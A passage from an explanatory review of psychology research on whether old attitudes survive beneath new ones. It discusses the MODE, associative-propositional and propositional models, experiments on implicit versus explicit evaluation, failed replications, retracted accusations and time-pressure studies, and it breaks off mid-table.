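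None of these shoppers had changed their mind. Their hurried and considered choices differed because they had one overall evaluation of each store and some facts they could consult if they tried. A difference between fast and slow responses therefore isn't enough to show that a person has stored a second evaluation.

The MODE model is less flattering to the woman than Wilson's. If she reacts badly to dogs when she is off guard, her stored evaluation of dogs is negative. When someone asks her opinion, she thinks of the neighbour's friendly spaniel, or of how unfair it would be to blame every dog for one bite, and gives a kinder answer. Her old dislike is still the only evaluation she has stored, with no newer attitude on top of it, and she has found reasons not to go along with it. If good experiences had changed the stored evaluation, her hurried and considered answers would both be favourable,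 and none of the old evaluation would have to remain.

If the woman told enough people that she likes dogs, her kinder answer might eventually become the stored evaluation, and "good" might start to come to mind first. Fazio and colleagues found that people who state an attitude repeatedly can then report it faster, and that the object has a larger effect as a prime. Under MODE, people can form the link between an object and its evaluation by reasoning or by observing their own behaviour, as well as through repeated pairings, so evidence that an argument has changed someone's fast response does not count against the model.

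An IAT score of +0.3 could reflect either one mildly positive link or a strong positive link partly offset by a negative one. Evaluative priming can help separate these cases if researchers compare each adjective with its own baseline and analyze good and bad adjectives separately. Under the metacognitive model, the word "smoking" should make the former smoker quicker to classify both "appealing" and "disgusting", whereas a single stored evaluation should speed up only one of them. Petty and colleagues cite studies that found automatic associations with both good and bad in people who were openly ambivalent. Testing people who say their old attitude is gone would be more informative.

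### Feelings checked against beliefs

In 2006 Bertram Gawronski and Galen Bodenhausen proposed the associative-propositional evaluation model, in which people store feelings associated with an object and beliefs about it, but no overall attitude. A fast measure picks up the feeling that the object arouses. A slow measure gives the person time to put the feeling into words, such as "I dislike dogs", and to check whether the statement is consistent with other beliefs that come to mind.

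For the woman, "I dislike dogs" conflicts with "most dogs are harmless" and "I enjoy walking my neighbour's spaniel". She can resolve the conflict by rejecting "I dislike dogs", but this does not change the association that produced the feeling. The next time a dog runs towards her, she will feel the dislike again and have to reject the statement again. In the metacognitive model, she can instead retrieve her earlier rejection from memory.

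That suggests a way to tell the two models apart. If the woman checks her feeling afresh each time, her considered answer should depend on which beliefs come to mind, and it could be quite different in a vet's waiting room next to a snarling terrier. A stored tag should make her answer steadier. But Petty and colleagues allow that people may learn to apply a tag in some settings and not in others, so their model would not be refuted if her answer changed in the waiting room.

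Petty and colleagues have a general objection to theories without stored evaluations. Under these theories, someone can store the fact that being lazy is bad, and that Fred is lazy, but not that Fred is bad, and Petty and colleagues see no clear reason why memory would work that way. They also cite research in which people who already had an attitude often used it without retrieving the details behind it. This is a good argument that people store some evaluations, but it doesn't show that they store one for everything they are asked about.

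### Old and new beliefs

The most radical alternative explains evaluations without associations. Jan De Houwer has argued that both fast and slow evaluations depend on propositions, which are mental statements that can be true or false. An association only links sunscreen with skin cancer, while a proposition also specifies whether sunscreen prevents skin cancer or causes it. De Houwer, Van Dessel and Moran, in *Attitudes beyond associations*, review evidence on how people's evaluations respond to information about such relations and about whether a statement is true. Their position resembles Mandelbaum's view that implicit attitudes are beliefs.

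On this account, an old belief behind the woman's dislike, such as "dogs are dangerous", might survive alongside a newer one. If she learns something that changes her considered opinion, her fast response should change too, without needing dozens of pleasant encounters. Hurried and considered responses can still differ, because a person under time pressure may retrieve one belief and not another, or only part of a belief. For example, someone who has learned that "Jack is not smart" may remember only "Jack" and "smart".

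This flexibility makes the account difficult to refute, because it is compatible with both a gap between two measures and agreement between them. It would count against the account if people's fast responses consistently depended on what had appeared together with an object, regardless of relations they knew well. A strict dual-process theory, in which implicit evaluations come only from pairings, predicts this pattern. The best-known experiments supporting such a theory, by Rydell and colleagues, have failed to replicate.

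### Pairings against relations

To test whether pairings or relations influence evaluations more, researchers can, for example, repeatedly show a drug next to a disease that it prevents. The pairing should make the drug seem bad, but the relation should make it seem good. *How do explicit and implicit evaluations shift?* (Kurdi, Morehouse and Dunham, 2023) is a meta-analysis of research on this question, covering 660 effect sizes from 23,255 participants. Relations outweighed contradictory pairings on both explicit and implicit measures, though the effect of relations was smaller and varied more between studies on implicit measures.

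That is strong evidence against the view that implicit evaluations reflect only which things occur together. It is weaker evidence that they contain only propositions, because the effect could be smaller due to an opposing influence from pairings. *An Assimilative Effect of Stimulus Co-Occurrence on Evaluation Despite Contrasting Relational Information* reports three experiments on cases like Batman, who often appears alongside crime because he fights it. Being paired with something bad still made evaluations more negative, even though people knew the two were opposed.

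Other experiments suggest that implicit evaluations depend on how things are related. In *Implicit Evaluations Reflect Causal Information*, Kurdi, Morris and Cushman had 1,082 people watch a machine that dispensed rewards. Some objects switched the machine on, and others were merely present when the reward came out. Implicit evaluations reflected which objects had caused the reward, not just which had appeared with it.

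Someone who learns from the start that a drug prevents a disease has never held the opposite view, so experiments of this kind have limited bearing on changes of mind. Petty and colleagues cite evidence that the timing matters. People who hear "John is not clean" can store the description as "messy", but those who hear "John is clean" and only later learn that this is false are less likely to do so, and "clean" may stay linked to John. To test whether an old evaluation survives, people must first acquire one evaluation and then learn something that should change it.

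### Learning by experience and by inference

Kurdi and two colleagues ran such experiments using ideas from reinforcement learning, the study of how people, animals and machines learn from reward. They hoped to get past a stalemate in which psychologists could disagree about whether the same change in an implicit evaluation was "fast" or "slow", and had not agreed on what evidence would distinguish an association from a proposition. Reinforcement learning offers a sharper distinction, between model-free and model-based learning.

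A model-free learner keeps a running value for each option and changes it only after choosing that option and seeing what happens. A simple rule is

new value = old value + rate × (reward − old value)

Suppose an option's value starts at 0, the option always earns 5 points, and the learning rate is 0.5 (an illustrative figure). The value rises to 2.5 after one choice, then 3.75, then about 4.4. The steps shrink as the value gets closer to the reward, and they stop when the reward is fully expected. This takes little effort, but the learner keeps no record of why the option earned points.

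A model-based learner has a map of what leads to what. Melnikoff and Kurdi (2025), in *Model-based algorithms shape automatic evaluative processing*, give the example of a driver who usually takes exit 1 because it leads to the cheapest petrol station. When the driver hears that the station off exit 2 is now cheaper, the driver's model-based evaluation of the exits changes immediately. The model-free evaluation continues to favour exit 1 until the driver has tried the exits again at the new prices.

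If implicit evaluations are purely model-free, news and arguments can change what people say without changing the old evaluation. This would give Wilson's claim about slow change a precise basis. If implicit evaluations are partly model-based, a single fact could change them, provided the person can work out what follows from it.

Kurdi, Gershman and Banaji (2019), in *Model-free and model-based learning processes*, tested this with 2,354 people. Participants chose between members of two invented groups, the Laapians and the Niffians. For a given participant, choosing a Laapian might always bring up a horizontal bar and then a gain of five points, while choosing a Niffian brought up a vertical bar and a loss of five. After 20 choices, some participants moved on to a second phase, in which they saw only the bars, and the horizontal bar now led to a loss and the vertical bar to a gain. Choosing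 a Laapian had never led to a loss, so to work out that Laapians were now the wrong choice, participants had to connect Laapians with the horizontal bar and the horizontal bar with its new outcome.

When the researchers asked which group would earn points, participants' answers mostly reflected the change. Pooled over three studies, the second phase shifted these answers by 0.87 standard deviations but shifted IAT scores by only 0.03, which is effectively zero. Doubling the number of trials in the second phase made no difference, and participants who remembered perfectly which group led to which bar showed the same pattern.

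The old evaluation could still change, though. Other participants chose between the groups again in the second phase and experienced the new gains and losses themselves. Their IAT scores shifted by 0.42 standard deviations compared with those of people who completed only the first phase. The researchers concluded that implicit evaluations respond to experience but not to inference.

Kurdi and colleagues thought this might also explain why, in an earlier project, eight of 17 methods for reducing implicit racial bias worked and nine did not. Five of the successful methods gave people direct experience of Black people paired with good things, and the other three taught a very simple message in words. Eight of the nine methods that failed involved something more complicated, such as imagining another person's point of view. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers sorted the methods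 already knowing which had worked.

### The piglet experiments

Six years later Kurdi, this time with David Melnikoff, challenged the 2019 conclusion. The earlier studies had measured explicit evaluations by asking which group would earn points, and people can answer that correctly without liking the group. So in a replication with 751 people, Melnikoff and Kurdi also asked how warmly participants felt towards each group. As before, the second phase changed the choices but not the IAT scores, and it didn't change the warmth ratings either. People's explicit liking agreed with their implicit evaluations, and the earlier contrast had been between liking a group and knowing that choosing it would now lose points.

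Melnikoff and Kurdi suspected that participants had come to see the first group as good people who were generous with points. Neither group was present when the bars changed their meaning, so participants had no reason to think less of either one's character. Participants did rate the first group as more moral, and the second phase did not change this. But the evidence for this explanation is thin. The difference was just 0.09 standard deviations, and the data were only 1.09 times as likely if the difference was real as if it was not. Even if the explanation is wrong, the warmth ratings undermine the 2019 interpretation.

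To remove any question of character, the next experiment used a game called Oink Fest. Its 989 participants tried to win a contest by making a scrawny piglet grow. They powered a machine with either pinecones or seeds. One fuel made the machine dispense food and the other made it dispense water. Either food or water made the piglet grow, and the other made it shrink. After 20 rounds, a third of the participants learned that food and water had swapped effects. Another third learned that the next prize would go to the smallest piglet. For both groups, the better fuel was now the one they had been avoiding, but they could not use the fuels again before the test.

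This time IAT scores did change. The preference for the original fuel was 0.38 among people who received no such news, 0.21 among those who learned of the swap, and 0.22 among those with the new goal. Because the IAT also involves deliberate effort, Melnikoff and Kurdi used the pattern of errors to estimate how much of the change came from automatic reactions. They found a significant change in automatic reactions and none in people's ability to work out the right key or overcome a wrong impulse.

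A third experiment, with 832 people, replaced the IAT with the AMP, which does not require sorting by category. The preference fell from 0.21 to 0.03 after either kind of news, which was not reliably different from no preference. Together the two experiments are good evidence that an implicit evaluation can follow an inference the person has never acted on.

In the IAT experiment, the new information should have reversed the old preference but only weakened it. People's considered ratings also weakened without reversing, so the IAT result doesn't by itself show that an old evaluation persisted beneath a new one. In the AMP experiment, the old preference disappeared from the fast measure but partly remained in the slow one. If people had adopted a new explicit attitude and kept the old one as an implicit attitude, one would expect the opposite. However, a preference for pinecones that is a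 few minutes old may be much easier to change than a dislike of dogs that goes back to childhood.

An inference could reach a fast response in two ways. People might make the inference automatically while they take the test, or they might make it beforehand, when they hear the news, and use it to retrain their stored values. An artificial learning system called DYNA works in the second way. It simulates sequences of choices and outcomes and updates its model-free values as if they had happened. Similarly, a driver who heard at breakfast about the cheaper station could picture the drive a few times, and by the evening exit 2 would feel like the better exit.

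People can apply new information to earlier choices in a similar way, but they may need to understand how the task works. In *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values*, participants who knew that a shape's colour determined what came next used this knowledge when they rated the options. Another 21 people, who had not been told that colour mattered, showed only the effects of direct reward. This may partly explain why the piglet game, with its familiar story about food and water, produced a change when arbitrary groups and bars did not.

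If people retrain their stored values by imagining, a delay between the news and the test should make the change larger by giving them more time to retrain. Kurdi and colleagues had suggested such an experiment in 2019, and Melnikoff and Kurdi still listed the mechanism as untested. The result would help settle what is left in memory. Retraining would gradually overwrite the old value. If people instead work out the new evaluation during the test and combine it with the old one, the old value could still be at full strength, even in someone whose score had dropped to zero.

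## Experiments in which the old evaluation lingered

Several groups of psychologists have led people to form an evaluation in the laboratory, given them a reason to abandon it, and then measured their attitudes with both ratings and a fast test. If the ratings reverse while the fast scores still lean the old way, part of the first evaluation is still affecting people's responses. The groups reported this pattern between 2006 and 2010, but its meaning differs slightly between experiments.

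### Preferences between invented groups

In *Easier Done Than Undone* (2006), Gregg, Seibt and Banaji first tested how easily people form an implicit preference. They taught 46 pupils at a girls' school in Southampton about two invented peoples, the Niffites and the Luupites. Some pupils read a story in which one people massacred the other. Some sorted names for 240 trials, with a flattering or damning adjective appearing just before each name. The researchers asked the rest only to suppose that one people was peaceful and the other savage. Supposing produced an IAT preference about as strong as the story or the sorting did. The sample was small because the researchers excluded 14 pupils who mixed up the two peoples. But in a second experiment, with 64 students, supposing that two new groups were equivalent to two familiar ones was enough to transfer the preference to the new pair.

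The next two experiments tried to undo a preference of this kind. In the first, 48 Yale students read the story, did the sorting, rated the two peoples and took an IAT. The experimenter then told half of them that the program should have varied which of the two peoples it portrayed as good, but because of an error it always chose the same one, so they had learned everything the wrong way round. She asked them to redo the ratings and the IAT while supposing the opposite. She asked the other students to repeat both tasks, saying the computer had failed to save their data.

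The students who supposed the opposite reversed their ratings, but their IAT scores still showed a preference for the people they had first learned to like. The preference shrank a little, but with only 24 students in each half, the drop could easily have been due to chance.

These students may not have changed their minds at all. The experimenter had asked them to suppose something, and they may have reversed their ratings to oblige her. In that case they had only their original evaluation, and the IAT measured it correctly. Gregg and colleagues doubted this explanation because of informal follow-up questions, but they designed their last experiment to give people a better reason to change their minds.

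This time 48 students in Würzburg read the story and then split into three groups of 16. The "suppose" group read that the two peoples had switched characters, with a short explanation that the massacre had shocked the aggressors into reform and driven the victims to terrorism. The "unlearn" group read a sequel, longer than the original story, in which the aggressors overthrew their dictatorship and tried to make amends, until the victims assassinated the aggressors' president on a state visit. A control group read about the plants and animals of the region.

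Ratings reversed in both the "suppose" and "unlearn" groups, although the new preferences were weaker than the old ones. IAT scores did not reverse in either group. In the "unlearn" group, the old preference was, if anything, slightly stronger after the sequel. In the "suppose" group, it fell significantly, by more than in the control group, and no longer differed reliably from zero.

A few sentences weakened the preference while pages of vivid detail did not, which is strange, and with 16 people in a group, a handful of unusual scores could be responsible. Foroni and Mayr, whose work Gregg and colleagues discuss, found the opposite. A science-fiction story about radioactive flowers and nutritious insects weakened people's implicit preference for flowers over insects, while a plain instruction to believe the same thing had no effect. The preference did not change direction in either set of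 experiments, but the results don't show what kind of information best weakens an old preference.

The Yale students' IAT scores were reliably in the old direction. This is hard to explain just by the IAT responding less than ratings do to what people read or suppose. If the students had only one evaluation and it had reversed, an insensitive test should have given a weak score in the new direction or a score near zero. Supposing had also been enough to create an IAT preference in Gregg and colleagues' earlier experiments, so the test could detect its effects. But they could not directly compare the changes in IAT scores and ratings, since the measures use different scales.

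A more serious problem with the Würzburg experiment is that the sequel did not contradict the first story. The aggressors reformed, but they had still carried out the massacre. Someone who considered everything they knew about the aggressors might reasonably have mixed feelings about them without keeping an evaluation they had rejected. The rating scale was about what participants thought and felt now, which may have led them to judge only the reformed aggressors. The Yale experiment does not have this problem, because the first portrayal was supposedly a mistake, but the Yale students may only have been playing along. The two experiments partly make up for each other's weaknesses, but neither is conclusive.

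Gregg and colleagues compared an implicit preference to a well-known picture of a Dalmatian made of black blotches. The dog takes a while to find, but after that it is impossible not to see. They claimed that implicit preferences are harder to undo than to create, not that they never change, and other researchers have since reversed implicit scores within a single session. They also thought that psychologists were too quick to call implicit attitudes malleable. A statistically significant drop shows that a score can move, but they wanted to know whether it changed direction and came to agree with people's ratings. If a significant drop were enough, their own "suppose" group would count as evidence of change.

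### Signs of conflict after a change of mind

When an implicit preference weakens without reversing, the old evaluation may have been partly erased, or it may be intact and opposed by a new one. Petty's group published four experiments in 2006 that looked for signs of conflict between the two.

In the first experiment, as Petty and colleagues describe it, participants formed a good or bad impression of a stranger through evaluative conditioning, which repeatedly paired him with pleasant or unpleasant things. This changed both their ratings of him and their scores on evaluative priming. Participants then learned his opinions on several important issues. Because people tend to like those who agree with them, the researchers could make him more likeable by giving him the participant's own opinions, or less likeable by giving him different ones. The opinions fitted the first impression for some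 participants and contradicted it for others.

When the opinions fitted the first impression, the two measures agreed. When the opinions contradicted it, they affected participants' ratings more than their priming scores, which were closer to neutral than those of people who had no reason to change. Petty and Jarvis had described a similar result in 1998 with two men called Eddie and Phil. According to Gregg and colleagues, participants in that study rated the men only by how far the men shared their opinions, but their priming scores still reflected the conditioning as well.

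A score near neutral fits the metacognitive model, but a single evaluation that had moved halfway would produce the same score. The other three experiments are more informative because they tested for signs of conflict, which a single near-neutral evaluation would not cause. In one, people who had changed their attitude showed less confidence on an implicit measure but did not report feeling less sure. In the other two, they examined new information relevant to the attitude more closely than people whose attitude had stayed the same.

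In these experiments, unlike in the same group's correlational work on self-esteem, the researchers decided who would change their mind. However, only the people who changed had just received contradictory information. Anyone who hears that a man is pleasant and then that he isn't has a good reason to read the next thing about him carefully, even if none of the first impression remains. The experiment on confidence is some evidence against this explanation, because people who had merely become wary would probably have said they felt less sure. Testing people a week later, when the surprise had worn off, would be a better check.

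### The amount of opposing information

In the experiments described so far, everyone who was supposed to change their mind received about the same amount of contrary information. Rydell and colleagues varied the amount in work published in 2007. Participants first learned 100 things about a man called Bob that gave a consistent impression of him, then anywhere from none to 100 things that suggested the opposite. Their ratings of Bob changed after relatively little opposing information, while their implicit evaluations changed slowly, roughly in proportion to how much of it they had received.

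This is direct evidence for the claim by Wilson, Lindsey and Schooler that implicit attitudes change slowly. Rydell's group argued that the difference arises because explicit attitudes follow rules, which people can apply at once, while implicit attitudes build up from repeated pairings.

Slow change is not the same as survival, though. Suppose that someone's implicit evaluation is simply the average of everything they have learned, with +1 for each good thing about Bob and −1 for each bad one. After 100 good things it is +1. After 20 bad ones it is

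(100 − 20) / 120 = 0.67

and it then falls to 0.25 after 60 bad ones and to 0 after 100. At most of these points the person would still seem to like Bob on a fast test, although they might already have said that they dislike him. But the old evaluation would not be sitting intact beneath a new one. The new information would have diluted it, and enough of that information would leave hardly any trace of it.

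If the new evaluation merely overrides the old one, the old one should still be at full strength whenever the override fails. If the new evaluation dilutes the old one, the woman who disliked dogs would have almost no dislike left to override after a thousand pleasant encounters. The 2007 results cannot show which happened, because dilution and override can produce the same scores while people are learning.

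Heycke (2018) points out in a doctoral dissertation, *Contingency Awareness in Evaluative Conditioning*, that a slow change in IAT scores might mean only that the IAT is less sensitive than a rating scale. Rydell and McConnell had raised this possibility about their own similar experiments. A noisy test can miss a small change that a rating scale picks up, and it may take many more opposing statements before its scores move noticeably. This explanation fits scores that lag behind the ratings better than it fits scores that remain clearly on the other side of zero, as the Yale students' scores did.

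### Re-examining the original evidence

In two experiments reported in Wyer's *You Never Get a Second Chance to Make a First (Implicit) Impression* (2010), participants formed an impression of a man based on the social group they thought he belonged to, and some also read detailed evidence of how he had behaved. Half the participants later had reason to think he belonged to a different group, though they learned nothing new about his behaviour. They corrected their explicit impressions, but their implicit impressions still reflected what they had first believed.

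In the second experiment, Wyer let some participants review the original evidence of the man's behaviour. Their implicit impressions then changed too.

One explanation for the lingering evaluation is that people have corrected their first belief but not the memories it shaped. Suppose you believe that a man belongs to a gang of burglars, and you read that he stood outside a house until long after dark. You later learn that he is a police officer. You will probably say at once that you were wrong about him, but you may still remember him lurking in the dark until you think about that evening again and realise that he was guarding the house.

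That is hard to reconcile with the idea that implicit impressions change only as new good or bad experiences accumulate, because Wyer's participants had no new evidence about the man's behaviour. But they spent more time thinking about him as a member of the new group, which might have strengthened a new evaluation without removing the old one. If Wyer's result applies to long-standing attitudes, the woman might make more progress by reconsidering the spaniel that bit her, which may have been in pain, than by meeting a few more friendly dogs.

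### Flashed words and described behaviour

The most striking gap between implicit and explicit evaluations came from an experiment that Rydell, McConnell, Mackie and Strain published in 2006, in which 50 people also learned about a man called Bob. On each trial, a pleasant or unpleasant word flashed on the screen for 25 milliseconds, which the researchers believed was too brief for people to read it. Bob's photograph immediately replaced the word, and about a quarter of a second later, a description of a good or bad behaviour appeared below the photograph. Participants guessed whether the behaviour was typical of Bob, and the computer told them whether they were right.

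For half the participants, the feedback in the first 100 trials showed that Bob was a good man, while the flashed words were all unpleasant. In the next 100 trials, the feedback showed that he was a bad man, and the words were pleasant. The other half had the two sets of trials in the opposite order. Participants rated Bob and took an IAT after each set. Both times, their ratings matched Bob's behaviour but their IAT scores matched the flashed words, so they could say they liked Bob while the IAT indicated that they disliked him, or the reverse. At the end, participants could not pick out the flashed words from a list, so they seemed to have formed an evaluation without knowing what it was based on.

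The experiment seemed to show that people could acquire two opposite evaluations at the same time, and many psychologists took it as some of the best evidence for two separate learning systems. But it was never good evidence that old evaluations linger. The IAT scores reversed along with the flashed words, so by the end participants' first implicit evaluation of Bob no longer showed on either measure.

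Psychologists outside the original team have not been able to reproduce the result. In *Of two minds or one?*, Heycke and colleagues (2018) made two attempts with preregistered hypotheses and analyses, one with 51 people in Cologne using a German translation of the materials and one with 57 students in Missouri using the original English. In both, IAT scores changed in the same direction as the ratings, in line with Bob's behaviour and against the flashed words. The Missouri data were about 34 times as likely if the words had no effect of the kind Rydell's group reported as if they had one.

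The replications also cast doubt on whether the words in the original experiment had been invisible. The participants in Cologne picked out 12.5 of the 20 flashed words on average, when guessing would have given them 10, even though the words had appeared for slightly less time than in 2006. Heycke gives a likely reason why the original recognition test did not show this. The test mixed the flashed words with supposedly new ones, but some of those, such as "candy" and "gun", had appeared in the descriptions of Bob's behaviour. Participants who chose them because they looked familiar would have scored lower, which could have hidden that they had seen some of the flashed words. In the replications, none of the new words had appeared earlier in the experiment.

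Heycke's group tested several durations to find one at which people could no longer recognise the words, and shortened the flash to 17 milliseconds for the students in Missouri. That may have been too short for the words to have any effect. However, *Of Two Minds* reports two later attempts, with 593 people in four countries, that used flashes of 13 to 27 milliseconds and again found very strong evidence against the effect. It calls the original result "replicably non-replicable". Rydell's group had published two similar studies, but nobody independent of the group has confirmed the 2006 result.

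The failed replications weaken the theory of two learning systems more than the claim that old evaluations linger. The experiments by Gregg, Petty and Wyer did not depend on hidden words. Their participants knew what they had read about each group or person, and the implicit and explicit measures diverged only after a later message gave participants a reason to change their evaluations. A single learning system could produce this result, for example if people recall an old belief more easily than its correction. The replications do count against the argument that implicit evaluations must be slow to change because the system behind them cannot understand descriptions. In both replications, IAT scores responded to descriptions of what Bob had done.

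The replications also gave slight evidence that the old evaluation lingered. In Missouri, the students' ratings of Bob moved by about two and a half standard deviations between the two tests. IAT scores moved by 0.80 among those who first learned that he was good, but by only 0.25 among those who first learned that he was bad, which the researchers could not distinguish from no change. In both experiments, participants who learned that Bob was good and then that he was bad still had IAT scores on the favourable side of zero after 100 trials of unfavourable information, even though their ratings of him had become unfavourable. People who had learned only that he was bad scored about zero.

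This could be some of their old liking for Bob, but the IAT compared him with strangers, and people may prefer a face they have seen 200 times to one they hardly know. The participants who still seemed to like him had also seen him twice as often as those who scored zero, and they were taking the IAT for the second time. Heycke noticed that good and bad information affected the scores differently and suggested that future studies look into it. A study could separate old liking from familiarity by adding a group that sees Bob just as often but learns only bad things about him.

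### Retracted accusations

Bad news about Bob does not make the earlier good news false, whereas a retraction gives people a clear reason to discard the earlier information completely, yet they often fail to. In a typical experiment, participants read that carelessly stored flammable materials caused a warehouse fire, and then read that this was not true. When later asked why the fire spread so fast, many still mention the flammable materials. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

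It is less clear that the same thing happens with impressions of people. *Did he or didn’t he?* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with about 300 people each. Participants read 27 statements about a man called John, most of them mundane, such as that he likes to sing in the car. The thirteenth statement was an accusation that he had done something bad, and the fifteenth added a detail that fitted it. A third of the participants read a retraction of the accusation as the nineteenth statement, a third read the accusation but no retraction, and a third read something harmless in place of the accusation. Participants rated John's likeability only at the end, because the same researchers had found no lasting influence in earlier experiments with repeated ratings, which might have drawn attention to the retraction.

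The table shows how much less (or more) people liked John than those who never read the accusation, on a seven-point scale.

| Accusation | Not retracted | Retracted |
|---|---|---|
| He had an affair with his best friend's wife | −0.74 | −0.15 |
| He kicked his dog hard in the head | −1.51 | −0.31 |
| He cut down his neighbours' beloved tree | −0.69 | +0.08 |

Of the three retracted accusations, only the one about the dog had a lasting effect that differed reliably from zero, with about a fifth of the damage to John's reputation remaining. Participants' answers to questions about John's behaviour showed the same pattern, with a small lasting effect for the dog and no detectable effect for the affair or the tree.

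Mickelberg and colleagues combined the three experiments and could not tell whether there was an overall effect. They estimated the effect on likeability at −0.13 in standardised units, with a plausible range from −0.35 to +0.09, which includes both a modest effect and none. The result was still inconclusive when they added their earlier experiments. They also could not show, for the affair or the tree, that any remaining effect was negligible. They suggest that the true effect may be very small, in which case experiments of this size would detect it only some of the time.

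The results show that people's considered opinions of a stranger mostly recover after a clear retraction, much as explicit impressions did in Wyer's experiments. The three experiments did not test whether an implicit evaluation of John survived, since participants had time to think about every answer and none took an IAT or a priming task after reading that he had not kicked the dog.

Retractions seem to work less well when the accusation fits what people already believe. In earlier work by the same group, a retracted diagnosis of schizophrenia or depression still made people judge a patient more negatively. In a study by Thorson, a corrected allegation that a politician had taken money from a convicted felon still did harm, but only among supporters of the other party. By contrast, Ecker and Rodricks found that people completely revised their opinion of an unfamiliar student once they learned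 that he had not slapped his girlfriend. Prejudice against the mentally ill or against a rival party might keep an impression negative even after people stop believing the accusation.

Another explanation is that a retraction can leave something unexplained, and people prefer a false explanation to none. In the experiment with the dog, participants also read that John and his wife had taken his dog to the vet for a head injury. Retracting the claim that he had kicked it left the injury unexplained, which might be why the accusation about the dog was the only one with a lasting effect. But participants in the experiment with the tree also learned that the tree was gone and that John was enjoying his new view of the river. The retraction left the tree's disappearance unexplained too, yet participants did not end up liking him less.

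## Time pressure, mental load and unguarded behaviour

The participants who judged John could take as long as they liked to answer, and the dual-attitude model does not predict that an old evaluation will show then. A better test is to hurry people or put them under cognitive load by giving them a second task, such as remembering a string of digits, to occupy their attention.

### Load while learning and load while responding

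Suppose that a woman who dislikes dogs reads an article about how rarely they bite. If she is trying to remember a phone number as she reads, she may take in the words without working out what they mean for her opinion. When someone asks her about dogs the next day, she will say that she dislikes them, however long she has to think. But this doesn't show that an old evaluation survived a change of mind, because she never changed her mind. (Mann and Ferguson used this kind of load in an experiment on first impressions.)

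Now suppose she reads the article without distraction and decides she has been unfair to dogs. The next day, someone asks her about dogs while she is keeping a phone number in mind. The load came too late to affect what she learned, so it can only affect what she retrieves. If she says she dislikes dogs, but would have said she likes them without the load, her old evaluation may have survived.

| | Her answer at leisure | Her answer under load |
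|---|---|---|
| She read the article at leisure | Likes dogs | Dislikes dogs, if the model is right |
| She read the article under load | Dislikes dogs | Dislikes dogs |

Her answer under load is the same in both rows, so a researcher also needs her answer at leisure to know whether she ever changed her mind. This is often hard to establish outside the laboratory. A nurse who hears about a new procedure at the end of a night shift and goes back to the old one during the next busy shift may have failed either to learn the new procedure or to recall it.

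### Hurried answers after people explain their attitudes

Wilson had spent years studying what happens when people explain why they like or dislike something. According to Wilson and Dunn, people have limited access to their real reasons, so they come up with reasons that seem plausible and are easy to think of, then adopt the attitude those reasons imply. A man who loves his old car might find its faults easier to describe than its charm, and end up thinking less of the car. In several experiments, the feelings people reported after explaining them predicted their later behaviour less well, as one would expect if the original attitude still guided it.

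A summary of one of Wilson's 1990s research grants, on the funding database Grantome, contains an early version of the dual-attitude hypothesis. Wilson's group predicted that people would end up with dual attitudes after analysing their reasons, provided their original attitude came to mind moderately easily.

The prediction left out people with very accessible attitudes, and there was reason to expect them to differ. *Attitudes as Object-Evaluation Associations* (Fazio, 2007) describes an experiment in which Hodges and Wilson had people report an attitude, explain it, and report it again. Answering quickly is a sign that an attitude comes to mind easily, and explaining had less influence on people who had answered quickly the first time. Their reasons were no closer to their original ratings than other people's were, but they relied less on those reasons when they reported the attitude again.

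In 2000, Wilson, Lindsey and Schooler reported that people who had analysed their reasons gave a new attitude when they could take their time, and something nearer the old one when they had to answer quickly. This fits the prediction, and the test was appropriate because the time pressure came after the attitude had changed. However, no independent group appears to have published a replication, so the model's central prediction has little direct support.

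These people also probably hadn't changed their minds in the ordinary sense. The man who has just listed his car's faults hasn't concluded that he was wrong to love it, and Wilson and Dunn say the new attitude may be temporary. If he has to answer quickly, the faults may not come to mind, and he will answer as he would have before the exercise. So the result shows that a few minutes of listing reasons doesn't erase an attitude, but an attitude someone has rejected for years might not come back so easily.

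Time pressure has a similar effect on what people say about themselves. Most people like the letters in their own name better than other letters, and psychologists use the strength of this preference as an implicit measure of self-esteem. Koole and colleagues asked people whether good and bad traits described them. Wilson and Dunn report that the answers were related to the name-letter scores only when people answered quickly or under mental load. This shows that hurried answers can be closer to implicit evaluations. It doesn't show that those evaluations are older, because nobody in the experiment had changed their opinion of themselves.

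### Other explanations for a hurried answer

Hurry or mental load might simply make people more candid, so that the employee who praised the manager's plan blurts out their real opinion. Olson and Fazio, in *Implicit and Explicit Measures of Attitudes*, describe two studies that make this a serious possibility. In the first, Nier gave people an IAT on race and a questionnaire about racism, and led some of them to believe that the experimenter could detect dishonest answers. The two measures correlated at .51 in that group and showed no correspondence among those who answered under normal conditions. In the second, Olson, Fazio and Hermann urged some participants to be neither boastful nor modest when describing themselves, which brought their explicit self-esteem closer to their implicit self-esteem.

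Neither study involved time pressure. If asking people to be honest is enough to close the gap, a hurried answer that agrees with an implicit measure may be the opinion the person held all along. Researchers could test this by asking everyone to be honest and then hurrying only half of them. Greater honesty is a less likely explanation on topics such as cars, where people have little reason to lie.

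Olson and Fazio prefer the MODE model's explanation, in which people have only one stored attitude and mental load stops them from correcting their first reaction. This could account for every result described so far without assuming that a new attitude is stored in memory.

Someone who does have a new attitude may just be slow to retrieve it. Recently learned facts often take longer to recall than familiar ones, and a person who runs out of time has to say something. Suppose that a group of people used to rate dogs at −2 on a scale from −3 to +3 and now rate them at +2. When the researcher hurries them, their average drops to +1. If a quarter of them fell back on the old evaluation, the average would be

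0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (−2) = 1

But it would be the same if nobody had any trace of the old evaluation and half of them, unable to recall an opinion in time, chose the middle of the scale:

0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1

An average that moves "nearer the old one" is therefore weak evidence that the old evaluation survives. The individual answers would be more informative, because some people would answer −2 only if the first explanation were right. It would also help to have a comparison group who had only ever learned good things about an invented animal. If hurrying made them less favourable by just as much, we would not need to suppose that the first group still had an old dislike. Both groups would need to have learned the good things equally recently and practised them equally often.

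A single memory system could also retrieve the older evaluation first, so even a clear return to −2 would not show that the two evaluations are stored separately. The strength of the response might also be misleading. Wilson and Dunn note that mental load can make a thought come to mind more readily when people are trying to suppress it. A man trying not to think badly of his neighbours could sound more hostile under load than he did before he changed his mind.

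### Scientific facts that contradict intuition

Psychologists who study attitudes rarely know what a participant used to think. Research on factual beliefs avoids this difficulty because children in many places have similar ideas about the natural world before they study science. For example, they think that the sun goes round the Earth and that plants are not alive. If those ideas survive a scientific education, they should interfere when adults judge statements that contradict them.

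Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, gave 65 students 200 statements to judge as true or false as fast as they could without making mistakes. The statements covered ten topics, including fractions, germs and evolution. Half had the same answer whether one relied on science or on a child's intuition, and half had different answers. These were four of the statements about astronomy:

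| Statement | A child's intuition | Science |
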